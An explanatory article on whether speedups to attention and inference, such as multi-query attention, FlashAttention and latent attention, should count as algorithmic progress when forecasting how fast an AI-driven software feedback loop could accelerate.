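# Whether faster attention and cheaper inference count as algorithmic progress in estimates of AI takeoff

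## Background: how attention uses hardware, and why takeoff estimates need a measure of software progress

Algorithmic progress is the part of AI's improvement that comes from better methods rather than from more or faster chips. Forecasters need a measure of it when they estimate an AI takeoff, the period in which AI systems would go from roughly matching human researchers to far surpassing them, because AI systems that improve AI software are one possible cause of a fast takeoff. Most published estimates for language models track how much computation it takes to train a model to a given level of performance. But many of the best-known improvements since 2019 have made models cheaper to run after training, mostly by speeding up an operation called attention or reducing the memory it needs. Researchers disagree about whether to count these improvements as algorithmic progress, and how much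 weight to give them.

In *Fast Transformer Decoding*, Shazeer (2019) changed one detail of attention in a small translation model, which cut the time for each step of text generation from 47 to 3.9 milliseconds. The time for a training step only fell from 433 to 425 milliseconds, and the model's quality dropped very slightly. The software therefore improved about twelvefold when measured by the time to generate text, but hardly at all when measured by the time to train. Takeoff models usually represent software progress with a single number, which cannot capture both results.

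### Attention

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and writes by predicting one token after another. Most current models are based on the transformer, a network design that Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues introduced in *Attention Is All You Need* (2017). A transformer represents each token as a vector, or list of numbers, and attention is the step that mixes information from other tokens into that vector.

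The model multiplies each token's vector by three learned matrices and so obtains three new vectors: a query, a key and a value. To update a token, it takes the dot product of that token's query with the key of every token in view, which gives one score per token. A function named softmax turns the scores into positive weights that add up to one, and the output is the sum of the values, each multiplied by its weight. With the queries, keys and values stacked into matrices Q, K and V, the whole operation is

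Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d_k) V

where d_k is the length of a key. Suppose a query scores 2, 1 and 0 against three tokens after the scaling. Softmax gives weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, so the output is two-thirds the first token's value with smaller portions of the other two. The division by √d_k is there because dot products of long vectors tend to be large, and large scores push softmax into a region where training signals almost vanish.

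A transformer runs several attention operations, called heads, in parallel, each with its own smaller queries, keys and values. The original model had eight heads, each with vectors of length 64, and joined their outputs into one vector of length 512. A feed-forward network then processes each token separately, and attention and this network together make up a layer. The original model had six layers in the part that generates text, while large models now have dozens. A mask in that part prevents each token from using information from later tokens.

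Attention scores each token's query against every earlier token's key, so a text twice as long needs about four times as many scores.

### Prefill, decode and the KV cache

Running a trained model has two phases. In prefill, the model processes the whole prompt at once. In decode, it generates the answer one token at a time, because each new token is part of the input for the next. Training resembles prefill because the full text is already available, so the hardware can work on all positions in parallel.

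During decoding, the mask keeps later tokens from influencing earlier ones, so the keys and values of old tokens never change. Serving software stores them in the KV cache and computes a query, key and value for only the newest token, instead of reprocessing the whole text at every step. *MAPLE* (2025), a paper on prompts that contain many worked examples, gives the number of operations with and without a cache. Without one, a step over n tokens takes on the order of n·d² + n²·d operations per layer, where d is the length of the token vectors. With one, it takes on the order of d² + n·d, which is smaller by a factor of n. At ten thousand tokens, the cache therefore reduces the arithmetic per step by a factor of roughly ten thousand.

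The price is memory. For each token of context, the cache takes up

2 × layers × key-value heads × head dimension × bytes per number

The 2 stands for one key and one value. The formula counts key-value heads because some designs let several query heads share one set of keys and values. For example, a model with 80 layers and 64 heads of dimension 128, each with its own keys and values, needs 2 × 80 × 64 × 128 × 2 = 2,621,440 bytes, or about 2.6 MB, per token at two bytes per number. A single user's conversation of 10,000 tokens then needs 26 GB, and one of 100,000 tokens needs 262 GB.

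The formula agrees with figures for real systems. *Efficiently Scaling Transformer Inference* (Pope, Douglas et al., 2022) gives a cache size of 3 TB for a model with more than 500 billion parameters serving 512 sequences of 2,048 tokens each, which is three times the size of the parameters. The paper's test model, Google's PaLM 540B, had 118 layers and 48 key-value heads of dimension 128, for which the formula also gives 3 TB. For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, *Understanding Bottlenecks for Efficiently Serving LLM Inference With KV Offloading* (2026) reports about 500 KB per token. That model has more layers than the 80-layer example but only eight key-value heads, so its cache is five times smaller per token.

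### Why memory, more than arithmetic, limits decoding

Three numbers describe a chip here. Arithmetic speed, in floating-point operations per second (FLOP/s), is how fast the chip multiplies and adds. Memory capacity is how many bytes it can store close by. Memory bandwidth is how many bytes per second it can move from that memory to the arithmetic units. The TPU v4, the Google chip that Pope and colleagues used, performs 275 trillion operations per second, holds 32 GiB and moves 1,200 GB per second. It can therefore do about 230 operations in the time it takes to move one byte. A program that does fewer operations per byte moved leaves some of the arithmetic units idle.

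Decoding does far less. In the 80-layer example with 10,000 tokens of context, each new token requires a pass over all 26 GB of cache. At 1,200 GB per second that takes about 22 milliseconds. The arithmetic on those bytes is roughly one multiplication and one addition per stored number, about 26 billion operations, and the chip could finish it in a tenth of a millisecond. The rest of the model adds little to this. A model of this shape has around 70 billion parameters, and at two operations per parameter the remaining work comes to about half a millisecond. (The example is too big for one TPU v4, but splitting it over several chips shortens the reading and the arithmetic alike, so the imbalance stays.)

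Batching, which means serving many users at once, solves half of the problem. The chip must also load the model's parameters at every step, but all users share those, so a larger batch means less loading per user. Each user's cache is private, so the amount of cache to read grows in proportion to the batch. Shazeer expressed this as a ratio of memory access to arithmetic. For training, the ratio is on the order of 1/k + 1/(b·n), where k is the head dimension, b the batch size and n the sequence length, and both terms are small in practice. For decoding, it is n/d + 1/b, where d is the model dimension. A larger batch shrinks the second term but not the first, which grows with the length of the text.

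Memory capacity also matters, because the caches of all users in a batch must fit alongside the parameters. When they do not fit, the operator must reduce the batch size b, and the 1/b term becomes significant again.

Prefill is much less limited by memory bandwidth because thousands of queries use the same keys and values after a single load. *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* (Ma and Patterson, 2026) describes prefill as often compute-bound and decode as memory-bound, and notes that operators often run the two phases on different servers. By its figures, the arithmetic speed of NVIDIA's chips rose 80-fold between 2012 and 2022, while memory bandwidth rose only 17-fold. The fast memory that AI chips use also became about 1.35 times as expensive per gigabyte between 2023 and 2025, while ordinary server memory got cheaper.

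Decoding is not always memory-bound. With short contexts and large batches, the feed-forward layers take most of the time, and Pope and colleagues found in their tests that a faster way of reading the cache made little difference in these cases. Reading the cache took a larger share of the running time as the context grew.

FLOP utilisation puts a number on the idleness. It is the share of a chip's advertised arithmetic speed that a real workload achieves. Pope and colleagues measured it for PaLM 540B on 64 chips, once with settings for quick replies and once with settings for cheap bulk processing:

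| Setting | Prefill | Decode |
|---|---|---|
| Quick replies | 43% | 14% |
| Cheap bulk processing | 76% | 33% |

Part of the shortfall comes from chips exchanging data with one another. PaLM also already had the small cache that results from Shazeer's change, so a model with a full-sized cache would have done worse on long texts. Counting arithmetic operations is therefore a poor way to measure progress in reducing the cost of decoding, because an engineer can cut that cost several-fold by giving the chip fewer bytes to move, while removing hardly any arithmetic.

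### The software feedback loop

Making AI systems cheaper to run matters for takeoff because they may come to do AI research. In *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) consider a developer whose AI systems can do all the work of improving AI software, with the stock of chips held fixed. Better software lets the same chips run more AI researchers, or better ones, which then improve the software further. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) point out that this software feedback loop could run quickly, because a company can use improved software almost at once, whereas better chips usually take years to design and manufacture.

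Whether the loop speeds up depends on how quickly new improvements become harder to find. Eth and Davidson illustrate this with a toy model in which one AI researcher writes one paper a month and two papers double efficiency. The same hardware can then run two AI researchers, four after the next doubling, and so on. The outcome depends on how many papers each further doubling takes.

| Doubling | AI researchers | Effort triples: papers, months | Effort grows by half: papers, months |
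|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1 | 2 papers, 2 months | 2 papers, 2 months |
| 2nd | 2 | 6 papers, 3 months | 3 papers, 1.5 months |
| 3rd | 4 | 18 papers, 4.5 months | 4.5 papers, 1.1 months |

If each doubling of efficiency requires three times as much effort as the last, progress slows, because the workforce only doubles. If it requires only one and a half times as much, each doubling takes three-quarters as long as the one before. Taken literally, this means efficiency becomes infinite after eight months. Nobody expects that, since physical limits would slow progress first, though perhaps only after very large gains.

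The returns parameter r is the number of times software doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort. If each software doubling takes twice the effort of the last, r is 1. If it takes three times the effort, r is about 0.63, and if it takes one and a half times, r is about 1.7. On fixed hardware, with research labour as the only limit, progress accelerates when r is above 1, is steadily exponential when r is 1, and fades when r is below 1. These results depend heavily on labour being the only limit. Chan and colleagues list several other possible limits, including the computing power that experiments need, tasks that resist automation, and the months that a large training run takes.

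Researchers tend to find the easier ideas in a field first, so each further gain takes more effort. Economists call this fishing out, and it pulls r down. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, estimated that doubling the density of computer chips took more than 18 times as many researchers by the time of their study as it did in the early 1970s. AI research uses up ideas too. For example, developers can remove duplicated text from their training data only once.

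The usual equation comes from the economist Charles Jones. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, gives it as

dA/dt = δ · L^λ · A^(1−β)

Here A is the level of software, L is research labour and δ is a constant. The exponent λ accounts for researchers duplicating one another's work, and β measures fishing out. If AI systems do all the research on fixed chips and A measures how cheaply they run, then L rises in proportion to A. The growth rate of A is then proportional to A^(λ−β), so it increases over time exactly when λ is larger than β. Eth and Davidson, and Chan and colleagues, define r as λ/β. Ord defines r as 1 + λ − β, which also equals 1 when λ = β but generally takes different values otherwise, so figures from the two conventions are not comparable.

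### Why the estimate needs a number for software progress

Researchers can't observe r directly, so they estimate it from historical data by dividing the growth rate of software by the growth rate of research effort. Published central estimates run from about 0.8 to 4. Suppose research effort doubles every year. If software doubles every 8 months, r is 1.5 and the loop accelerates. If software doubles every 16 months, r is 0.75 and the loop fades. So with the same data on research effort, a different measure of software progress can reverse the forecast.

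Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, tested how much this matters by drawing 200,000 combinations of inputs from ranges that span the published evidence. Learning the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether a self-sustaining acceleration occurs, compared with 24% for all the other inputs together. None of the draws in the slowest fifth of efficiency progress produced an acceleration, while 85% of those in the fastest fifth did. These shares depend on the ranges Tadepalli chose and are not probabilities of an actual event. The ranking of the uncertainties is the more useful result. Existing estimates of efficiency progress differ by a factor of about ten.

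They differ partly because efficiency can mean two things. Training efficiency is how little compute it takes to train a model to a given level of performance, and inference efficiency is how little hardware time it takes to run one at that level. Chan and colleagues observe that inference efficiency corresponds most directly to the number of AI researchers a company could run, but existing estimates of r for AI research use training efficiency, and nobody knows whether the two give similar returns. Eth and Davidson expected both kinds of efficiency to grow at roughly the same pace. Many improvements help both. Making an equally good model Z times smaller reduces the compute needed to run it by a factor of Z and the compute needed to train it by about Z², since the smaller model also needs less training data. Other methods, such as storing parameters at lower precision, mainly help inference.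 Eth and Davidson argue that these differences should roughly cancel, which is plausible for software as a whole but of little help in assessing a single technique. A developer with a fixed stock of chips would gain almost nothing from Shazeer's change while training a new model, but could run several times as many copies of any model that spent most of its time reading its cache.

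## FlashAttention: the same calculation, run faster

*FlashAttention* (Dao, Fu and colleagues, 2022) introduced a program that computes attention on a GPU, the kind of chip most AI developers use, while moving much less data between the chip's memories. The program uses the same formula as standard attention and gives the same result, apart from rounding, whereas Shazeer's change altered the model and slightly reduced its quality. In the paper's tests, language models trained up to three times faster.

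### Tiling and the running softmax

The NVIDIA A100, the GPU in the original experiments, has 40 to 80 GB of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which delivers 1.5 to 2 TB per second. It also has on-chip memory called SRAM, with 192 KB for each of its 108 processors. SRAM is about ten times as fast as HBM but totals only about 20 MB.

The ordinary method computes attention in three steps. It multiplies the queries by the keys to get a table of scores, S, and writes S to HBM. It reads S back, applies softmax, and writes the resulting table of weights, P. Then it reads P and the values, multiplies them, and writes the output. For a text of N tokens, S and P have N × N entries each, while the queries, keys and values have only N × d each, where d is the head dimension. In GPT-2, N is 1,024 and d is 64, so each table is 16 times as large as the queries. Moving these two tables in and out of HBM takes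 most of the time.

FlashAttention never writes S or P to HBM. It cuts the queries, keys and values into blocks that fit in SRAM. For each pair of blocks it computes the scores, turns them into weights, multiplies by the matching values, adds the result to a running output and discards the scores. Programmers had long used this technique, called tiling, for other memory-intensive calculations. Softmax makes tiling awkward because each weight is an exponential divided by the sum of the exponentials in its whole row, and the program has not yet computed the rest of the row.

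The program avoids this by keeping two extra numbers for each query: the largest score so far, m, and the sum of exponentials so far, ℓ. It computes the exponential of each score s as e^(s−m), because e^s would overflow for large scores. When a new block contains a larger score, the program multiplies the old sum and the old output by e^(m_old − m_new) to put them on the new scale.

Suppose one query has scores 1, 2, 3 and 0 against four tokens whose values are 10, 20, 30 and 40, and only two tokens fit in SRAM at a time.

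| Step | m | ℓ | Running output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Process block 1 (scores 1 and 2) | 2 | e⁻¹ + 1 = 1.368 | 10e⁻¹ + 20 = 23.68 |
| Rescale to the new maximum | 3 | 1.368e⁻¹ = 0.503 | 23.68e⁻¹ = 8.71 |
| Add block 2 (scores 3 and 0) | 3 | 0.503 + 1 + e⁻³ = 1.553 | 8.71 + 30 + 40e⁻³ = 40.70 |

The answer is 40.70 / 1.553 = 26.21, exactly what softmax over all four scores at once would give. (The example follows the second version of the program. The 2022 version also divided by ℓ after every block, which gives the same answer with more arithmetic.)

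### Recomputation and the count of memory accesses

Training processes each text twice, forward to make predictions and backward to work out how to change the parameters. The backward pass needs P again, so ordinary programs keep it in HBM. FlashAttention stores only the output, m, and ℓ, then reloads blocks of queries and keys and recomputes S and P. Recomputation normally saves memory but takes more time. Here it saves time as well, because the chip can recompute P faster than it can fetch it from HBM.

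Dao and colleagues measured one forward and backward pass of attention in GPT-2 medium on an A100, with texts of 1,024 tokens:

| | Ordinary method | FlashAttention |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic (billions of operations) | 66.6 | 75.2 |
| Data moved to and from HBM | 40.3 GB | 4.4 GB |
| Time | 41.7 ms | 7.3 ms |

FlashAttention did 13% more arithmetic in less than a fifth of the time.

The drop in traffic can be estimated from the size of the SRAM. If SRAM holds M numbers, the keys and values split into roughly Nd/M blocks. For each block, the program reads all the queries, which are Nd numbers. The total is on the order of N²d²/M memory accesses, compared with Nd + N² for the ordinary method, so for long texts FlashAttention needs about d²/M times as many. At two bytes per number, 100 KB of SRAM holds about 50,000 numbers, and with d = 64 the ratio is about one twelfth. This estimate ignores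 constant factors, but it is close to the measured ninefold reduction.

Dao and colleagues also proved that no exact method can improve on this growth rate for every SRAM size between d and Nd. The first version's HBM traffic was therefore already within a constant factor of the minimum possible on a single GPU. The gains in later versions came from other improvements.

### Speeds and text lengths in 2022

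On eight A100s, GPT-2 small trained in 2.7 days with FlashAttention, compared with 4.7 days for NVIDIA's Megatron-LM software (a 1.7-fold speedup) and 9.5 days for the widely used Hugging Face code (3.5-fold). All three models reached the same perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, of 18.2. The speedup was smaller against NVIDIA's very well-tuned program for BERT-large, a text-understanding model, which held the training speed record. FlashAttention cut that training time from 20.0 minutes to 17.4.

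With FlashAttention, the memory attention needs grows in proportion to N instead of N², which made longer texts practical. FlashAttention trained GPT-2 small with a context of 4,096 tokens in 3.6 days, faster than Megatron-LM trained it with 1,024, and reached a better perplexity of 17.5. A transformer also scored 61.4% on Path-X, a yes-or-no test with sequences of 16,000 tokens on which earlier transformers had run out of memory or done no better than chance. On a variant with 64,000 tokens, where a high score is easier to reach, a version that skips part of the score table, and so doesn't compute exact attention, scored 63.1%.

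### A new kernel for each chip

The first FlashAttention kernel (a program that runs on a GPU) reached only 25–40% of the A100's advertised arithmetic speed, while plain matrix multiplication can reach 80–90%. *FlashAttention-2* (Dao, 2023) traced the gap to how the kernel divided its work. The A100 can do 312 trillion matrix operations per second (312 TFLOP/s) but only 19.5 trillion operations of other kinds, so each softmax operation takes 16 times as long as a matrix operation. Version 2 removed some of the slower operations. Version 1 had also assigned each attention head to one processor, which left processors idle when texts were long and batches small, so version 2 split up the text as well. A third change reduced communication between groups of threads within each processor. These changes roughly doubled the speed, to 50–73% of the advertised figure.

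NVIDIA's next chip, the H100, has an advertised speed of 989 TFLOP/s, but version 2 reached only 35% of it. One reason is that version 2 did not use the H100's ability to multiply matrices in the background while its other units work. The H100 also computes only 3.9 trillion exponentials per second. With a head dimension of 128, attention needs 512 matrix operations for every exponential in its softmax, but the chip computes exponentials about 256 times more slowly, so they take half as long as all the matrix work. *FlashAttention-3* (Shah, Bikshandi and colleagues, 2024) has two groups of threads take turns, so that one computes its softmax while the chip multiplies matrices for the other. This and related changes raised utilisation to 75%.

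Version 3 does not run on the next chip, the B200, because NVIDIA replaced the matrix instructions that version 3 depends on, according to the PyTorch project. The B200 also more than doubled the speed of matrix multiplication without speeding up exponentials or on-chip memory. *FlashAttention-4* (Zadouri, Hoehnerbach and colleagues, 2026) calculated that exponentials now take as long as the matrix work in the forward pass, and that traffic to on-chip memory takes about 30% longer than the matrix work in the backward pass. Its kernel computes 10–25% of the exponentials with a polynomial approximation, on arithmetic units that would otherwise be mostly idle, and skips the rescaling step unless the maximum score has risen a lot. The kernel reached 71% of the chip's advertised speed and was up to 1.3 times as fast as NVIDIA's own library, though newer versions of that library have adopted many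 of the same techniques and are about as fast.

| Chip and advertised 16-bit speed | Previous kernel | New kernel |
|---|---|---|
| A100, 312 TFLOP/s | Version 1: 25–40% | Version 2: 50–73% |
| H100, 989 TFLOP/s | Version 2: 35% | Version 3: 75% |
| B200, 2,250 TFLOP/s | Version 3: does not run | Version 4: 71% |

These percentages are for attention alone, in 16-bit arithmetic. Newer chips run even faster with 8-bit or 4-bit numbers, but the result is slightly different. Shah and colleagues ran version 3 in 8-bit arithmetic at close to 1,200 TFLOP/s. In a test with a few very large entries, the typical error was 0.0091, compared with 0.00019 in 16-bit arithmetic.

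This work continued in late 2026. *FLAMIA* (2026) adapts attention training on Blackwell, the chip family that includes the B200, to 8-bit and 4-bit arithmetic. *Fused-Softmax for efficient quantized attention* (2026) reports that softmax again becomes the slowest stage below 8 bits, and that one of version 3's techniques does not carry over to AMD's chips. AI agents have begun to help write such kernels, as in *CAKE* (2026).

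### Why a count of operations misses the gain

Researchers often measure training efficiency by counting arithmetic operations. FlashAttention shows no gain by that measure, because the model learns the same thing from the same text with the same number of operations or slightly more. But it runs faster, so a developer who pays for chips by the hour spends 43% less to train GPT-2 small than with Megatron-LM. In *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), who also ran small training experiments, class FlashAttention as an algorithmic advance that helps at any scale of compute.

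Operation counts can also overstate progress. Before 2022, researchers had proposed many approximate forms of attention whose arithmetic grows almost in proportion to the length of the text. Dao and colleagues point out that many of these ran no faster than ordinary attention in practice, because their designers had cut arithmetic but ignored memory traffic. Counting operations would have shown large gains from those methods and none from FlashAttention.

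### The argument that such gains have a ceiling

Counting hours instead of operations raises a different problem. Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, classes FlashAttention among "optimizations" that depend on a particular chip and training set-up. Byrnes accepts that these matter as much for cost as any other improvement, but denies that they can add up to an exponential trend of, say, tenfold every two years, because a chip cannot exceed 100% of its peak speed and a number cannot take up less than one bit. New chips and larger clusters also keep undoing earlier work, so engineers have to keep optimising just to hold utilisation steady. An outsider who saw a company's utilisation stay about the same from year to year while its training runs grew would attribute all the growth to compute.

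Published figures for whole training runs mostly fit this account:

| Model and year | Chips | FLOP utilisation |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 type, 1.2 billion parameters, 2019 | 1 V100 | 30% |
| GPT-2 type, 8.3 billion parameters, 2019 | 512 V100s | about 23% |
| GPT type, 1 trillion parameters, 2021 | 3,072 A100s | 52% |
| Megatron-Turing NLG 530B, 2022 | 3,360 A100s | 36% |
| Google's PaLM 540B, 2022 | 6,144 TPU v4s | 46% |
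| ByteDance's 175-billion-parameter test model, 2024 | 12,288 GPUs | 55% |
| Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, 2024 | 16,000 H100s | 38–43% |
| Meta's Llama 4, 2025 | 32,000 H100s | 39% |

Utilisation is usually said to have stayed between 30% and 55%, but the reported figures aren't directly comparable. The 30% for 2019 comes from a single chip. *Megatron-LM* (2019) reports 39 TFLOP/s for one chip and 15.1 PFLOP/s for 512, which is about 29 TFLOP/s each, or 23%. So the best figure for large runs has more than doubled since 2019. The Llama 4 figure measures 8-bit arithmetic against the chip's 16-bit peak, and would be roughly half as high against the 8-bit peak.

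Utilization figures also depend on how operations are counted. *Efficient Large-Scale Language Model Training on GPU Clusters Using Megatron-LM* (2021), the source of the 52%, estimates training time with a formula that counts eight operations per parameter per token, including two for a forward pass that the chips repeat to save memory. *Efficient Parallelization Layouts for Large-Scale Distributed Model Training* (2023) recalculates two runs made with the same software, counting six operations plus those for attention. At 135 and 138 TFLOP/s per A100, the runs appear to reach 43–44% of peak, but the recalculation gives about 34%. Differences of ten percentage points between companies may therefore mean very little.

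Adding chips tends to lower utilisation, as Byrnes's account would predict. In *Using DeepSpeed and Megatron to Train Megatron-Turing NLG 530B* (2022), the speed per chip fell from 126 to 113 TFLOP/s as the cluster grew from 2,240 to 3,360 A100s, so 50% more chips gave only 35% more total speed. The main cause in large runs is communication between chips, which a better attention kernel cannot reduce. In *MegaScale* (2024), ByteDance's training system, overlapping communication with computation raised utilisation by 6.2 percentage points, while faster kernels for individual operations sped up training by only 1.7%.

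The practical ceiling is below 100% of a chip's advertised speed. *Democratizing AI* (2025) reports that plain multiplication of very large matrices reaches 90% of that speed on an A100 and only 65% on the AMD chips of the Frontier supercomputer. A run at 40% on chips like the A100 could therefore speed up by a factor of at most about 2.2.

### Counting one gain twice

Forecasters often estimate total progress by multiplying growth in compute by growth in algorithmic efficiency. FlashAttention shows how this can overstate progress. The best attention speed rose by a factor of 3.2, from 230 TFLOP/s with version 2 on the A100 to 740 with version 3 on the H100. The H100's advertised speed is also 3.2 times the A100's, and version 3 reaches 75% utilisation on the H100, about 2.1 times version 2's 35%. Multiplying these two gains would give a factor of about 6.7, roughly twice the actual increase.

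| How the credit is divided | Chip | Kernel | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip judged by advertised speed | 3.2× | 1.0× | 3.2× |
| Chip judged by its speed with the old kernel | 1.5× | 2.1× | 3.2× |
| Both credited in full | 3.2× | 2.1× | 6.8× |

Either of the first two rows is a fair account, but the third counts the same gain twice. The mistake is easy to make because NVIDIA's specification sheets list the chip's gain, while the FlashAttention-3 paper separately reports a kernel speedup of 1.5 to 2 times over version 2.

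Byrnes imagines a company that buys more chips, sees its utilisation drop from 60% to 40% because of communication problems, and brings it back to 60% through clever engineering. The engineers might record a 1.5-fold algorithmic improvement, although the larger cluster is only working as well as the smaller one did. In another example, staff adapt the training software to use the lower-precision numbers that a new chip supports. Byrnes suspects that this kind of accounting inflates the guess by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that algorithmic progress improves training about fourfold a year. Byrnes is speculating about a company's internal bookkeeping and has no experience of training language models.

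### What the kernels are worth on a fixed chip

A chip's advertised speed is of little use until somebody writes software that can exploit it. With FlashAttention-2, an H100 would have run attention only about 1.5 times as fast as an A100, despite having 3.2 times the advertised speed. Attributing all the progress to hardware, as in the first row of the table, leaves out the labour that made the hardware useful. This matters for any forecast that assumes compute will keep growing while research labour does not.

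The gains can also be large on a fixed chip. Dao trained a 1.3-billion-parameter model on the same A100s with different attention kernels. At a context of 8,000 tokens, speed per chip rose from 72 TFLOP/s without FlashAttention to 170 with version 1 and 220 with version 2, a threefold gain in about a year. At 2,000 tokens it rose only from 142 to 196, because attention is a smaller share of the computation in shorter contexts. Byrnes accepts gains of this kind, and guesses that optimisation on a fixed set-up might make a careless first implementation 20 times faster and one that is already some months old perhaps 3 times faster.

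So the remaining speedup depends on the starting point, and the software feedback loop would start with chips that engineers have already spent years tuning code for. With the stock of chips fixed, no new hardware would undo earlier work, so every improvement would count in full. But version 4 already runs attention at 71% of the B200's peak, so 16-bit attention on that chip can get at most 1.4 times faster. Lower precision raises the limit, and the 8-bit version on the H100 exceeded that chip's 16-bit peak. The chip's circuits limit this gain, though. The H100 runs 8-bit arithmetic at twice the speed of 16-bit but has no similar speedup for 4-bit. Work of this kind might double speed on a given chip once or twice, but a self-sustaining acceleration needs many more doublings.

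The limit applies to a fixed model design, and it differs between the phases of running a model. FlashAttention speeds up prefill as it does training. In decode, each step has only one new query per text, so S and P have a single row and create almost no traffic for FlashAttention to remove. Shah and colleagues listed inference as something they had yet to optimise. The remaining decode traffic comes from the KV cache, which exact attention has to read in full however good the kernel is. Cutting that traffic requires changing what the model stores.

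## Shrinking the KV cache by sharing or compressing keys and values

In full attention, the original design, every head has its own keys and values. Three other designs shrink the KV cache by storing less for each token. Multi-query attention shares one set of keys and values among all heads, grouped-query attention shares one set within each group of heads, and latent attention stores a short vector from which the model can rebuild every head's keys and values. A developer must train or retrain a model to use any of these designs, and its predictions can get better or worse.

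### One set of keys and values for all heads

For a text of m tokens, full attention with h heads stores keys of length k in a table of shape [h, m, k], and values in another table of the same shape. Shazeer removed the head dimension from both tables, leaving [m, k]. The queries keep their h heads, so each head still computes its own weights over the text, but all heads use the same keys and values.

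Sharing keys and values across heads lowers the ratio of memory access to arithmetic in decoding from n/d + 1/b to n/(d·h) + 1/d + 1/b, where n is the number of tokens, d the dimension of the token vectors, h the number of heads and b the batch size. With eight heads and n = d, the cache term drops from 1 to 1/8. The ratio was already small in training, so sharing improves it little there.

The matrices that produce keys and values shrink too. Shazeer used the freed parameters to widen the feed-forward layers from 4,096 to 5,440 units, so that both translation models had 211 million parameters. The times below are the step times from the background section divided by the number of tokens per step.

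| | Full attention | Multi-query attention |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity on validation text | 4.15 | 4.22 |
| Training time per token | 13.2 μs | 13.0 μs |
| Decoding time per token | 46 μs | 3.8 μs |

The paper reports the natural logarithm of perplexity as 1.424 for full attention and 1.439 for multi-query attention, so perplexity rose by 1.5%. In a second experiment, on a plain language model, perplexity rose from 29.9 to 30.2, or 1%. Translation scores barely differed, and multi-query attention scored highest of any variant when the program searched over four candidate translations at once.

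Shazeer also tried simpler ways to make the cache eight times smaller. A model with only one head, and so only one query per token, had a perplexity 10% above the baseline. A model with eight heads of length 16 instead of 128 had a perplexity 9% above it. Keeping all eight full-length queries avoided about five-sixths of these increases.

### One set for each group of heads

Multi-query attention replaces the keys and values of all heads with a single set, which is a more drastic cut in larger models because they have more heads. Ainslie, Lee-Thorp and colleagues (2023), in *GQA*, also found it unstable. They trained several medium-sized versions of T5, Google's family of text-to-text models, with multi-query attention from the start. The loss spiked often, and the finished models diverged as soon as they were fine-tuned on tasks with long inputs.

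Grouped-query attention divides the h query heads into G groups, and each group shares one key head and one value head. The cached keys and values each have the shape [G, m, k], so the cache is h/G times smaller than with full attention. Setting G to 1 gives multi-query attention, and setting it to h gives full attention.

Ainslie and colleagues also showed how to convert a trained model. They averaged the key matrices of all heads in a group into one, did the same with the value matrices, and continued the original training for another 5% of its steps. Averaging worked better than keeping one head's matrices or starting from random ones. The extra training took about 600 chip-days on Google's TPU v3, which implies about 12,000 for the whole original run on the same chips. They applied the method to T5 XXL, the largest T5 model, and scored the results on summarisation, translation and question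 answering:

| Model | Time per sample | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| XXL, full attention | 1.51 s | 47.2 |
| XXL, eight groups | 0.28 s | 47.1 |
| XXL, multi-query | 0.24 s | 46.6 |
| Large (a smaller T5), full attention | 0.37 s | 46.0 |

Using eight groups recovered 0.5 of the 0.6 points that multi-query attention lost, and the model was still more than five times as fast as with full attention. As the last row shows, a developer with a limit of about 0.3 seconds per sample could run the small model with full attention or the large one with a smaller cache, and the large one gives better answers.

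Ainslie and colleagues call their main summarisation score flawed. They did not train a grouped-query XXL model from scratch for comparison or report the time per training step. The converted model needed 5% more training compute and scored very slightly lower, so a measure of training efficiency would show a small loss.

### A compressed vector in place of keys and values

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, introduced latent attention in its DeepSeek-V2 model in 2024 and kept it in the next one. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) sets out the equations. Leaving positions aside, the model computes, for each token vector x and each head i,

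c = W_D · x

key_i = W_K,i · c

value_i = W_V,i · c

W_D compresses the token's vector into the latent vector c, which has 512 numbers. For head i, the learned matrices W_K,i and W_V,i expand c into a key and a value of 128 numbers each. DeepSeek-V3 has 128 heads, so full attention would store 2 × 128 × 128 = 32,768 numbers per token in each layer, while latent attention stores c. Every head still has its own keys and values, unlike in grouped-query attention, but the 16,384 numbers in a token's keys across all heads can vary in only 512 independent directions.

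If the model rebuilt all keys and values from the cache at every step, most of the benefit would disappear. With 10,000 tokens of context, rebuilding them would take about 336 billion operations per layer for each new token. DeepSeek's software avoids this by changing the order of multiplication. The score of a query q against an old token is qᵀ(W_K c), which equals (W_Kᵀq)ᵀc, so the program can transform the one new query instead of the 10,000 old vectors. Liu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Head Low-Rank Attention*, lay out the procedure in three steps:

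1. Multiply each head's query by that head's key matrix, which turns 128 numbers into 512.
2. Run attention directly on the cached vectors. All heads read the same vectors, as in multi-query attention.
3. Multiply each head's output, a weighted sum of cached vectors, by that head's value matrix, which turns 512 numbers back into 128.

Engineers call this absorption. The first and last steps together take about 34 million operations per layer regardless of context length, the same number as rebuilding the keys and values of one earlier token.

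Position encoding complicates this trick. Most current models use rotary position embedding (RoPE), which rotates each query and key by an angle that depends on the token's position, so that the score depends on the distance between the two tokens. If the model rotated the rebuilt keys, it would need a different transformed query for each old token, instead of one for the whole cache. Rotating c before expanding it also fails, because, as Liu and colleagues show, a general matrix applied after the rotation breaks the dependence on distance.

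DeepSeek therefore split each key in two. One part comes from c and contains no position information. The other is a short rotary key of 64 numbers, which the model computes directly from x and shares across all heads. The query has two matching parts, and the score is the sum of the two dot products, divided by √(128 + 64). The cache holds 512 + 64 = 576 numbers per token in each layer, 57 times fewer than full attention would need.

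Absorption increases the arithmetic because each head works with vectors of more than 500 numbers instead of 128. Meng and Pan (2026), in *GQLA*, calculate that DeepSeek's configuration performs about 242 operations for every byte of cache it reads, compared with about one for full attention. Latent attention does 4.25 times as much arithmetic on the cached tokens as full attention but moves 1/57 as many bytes.

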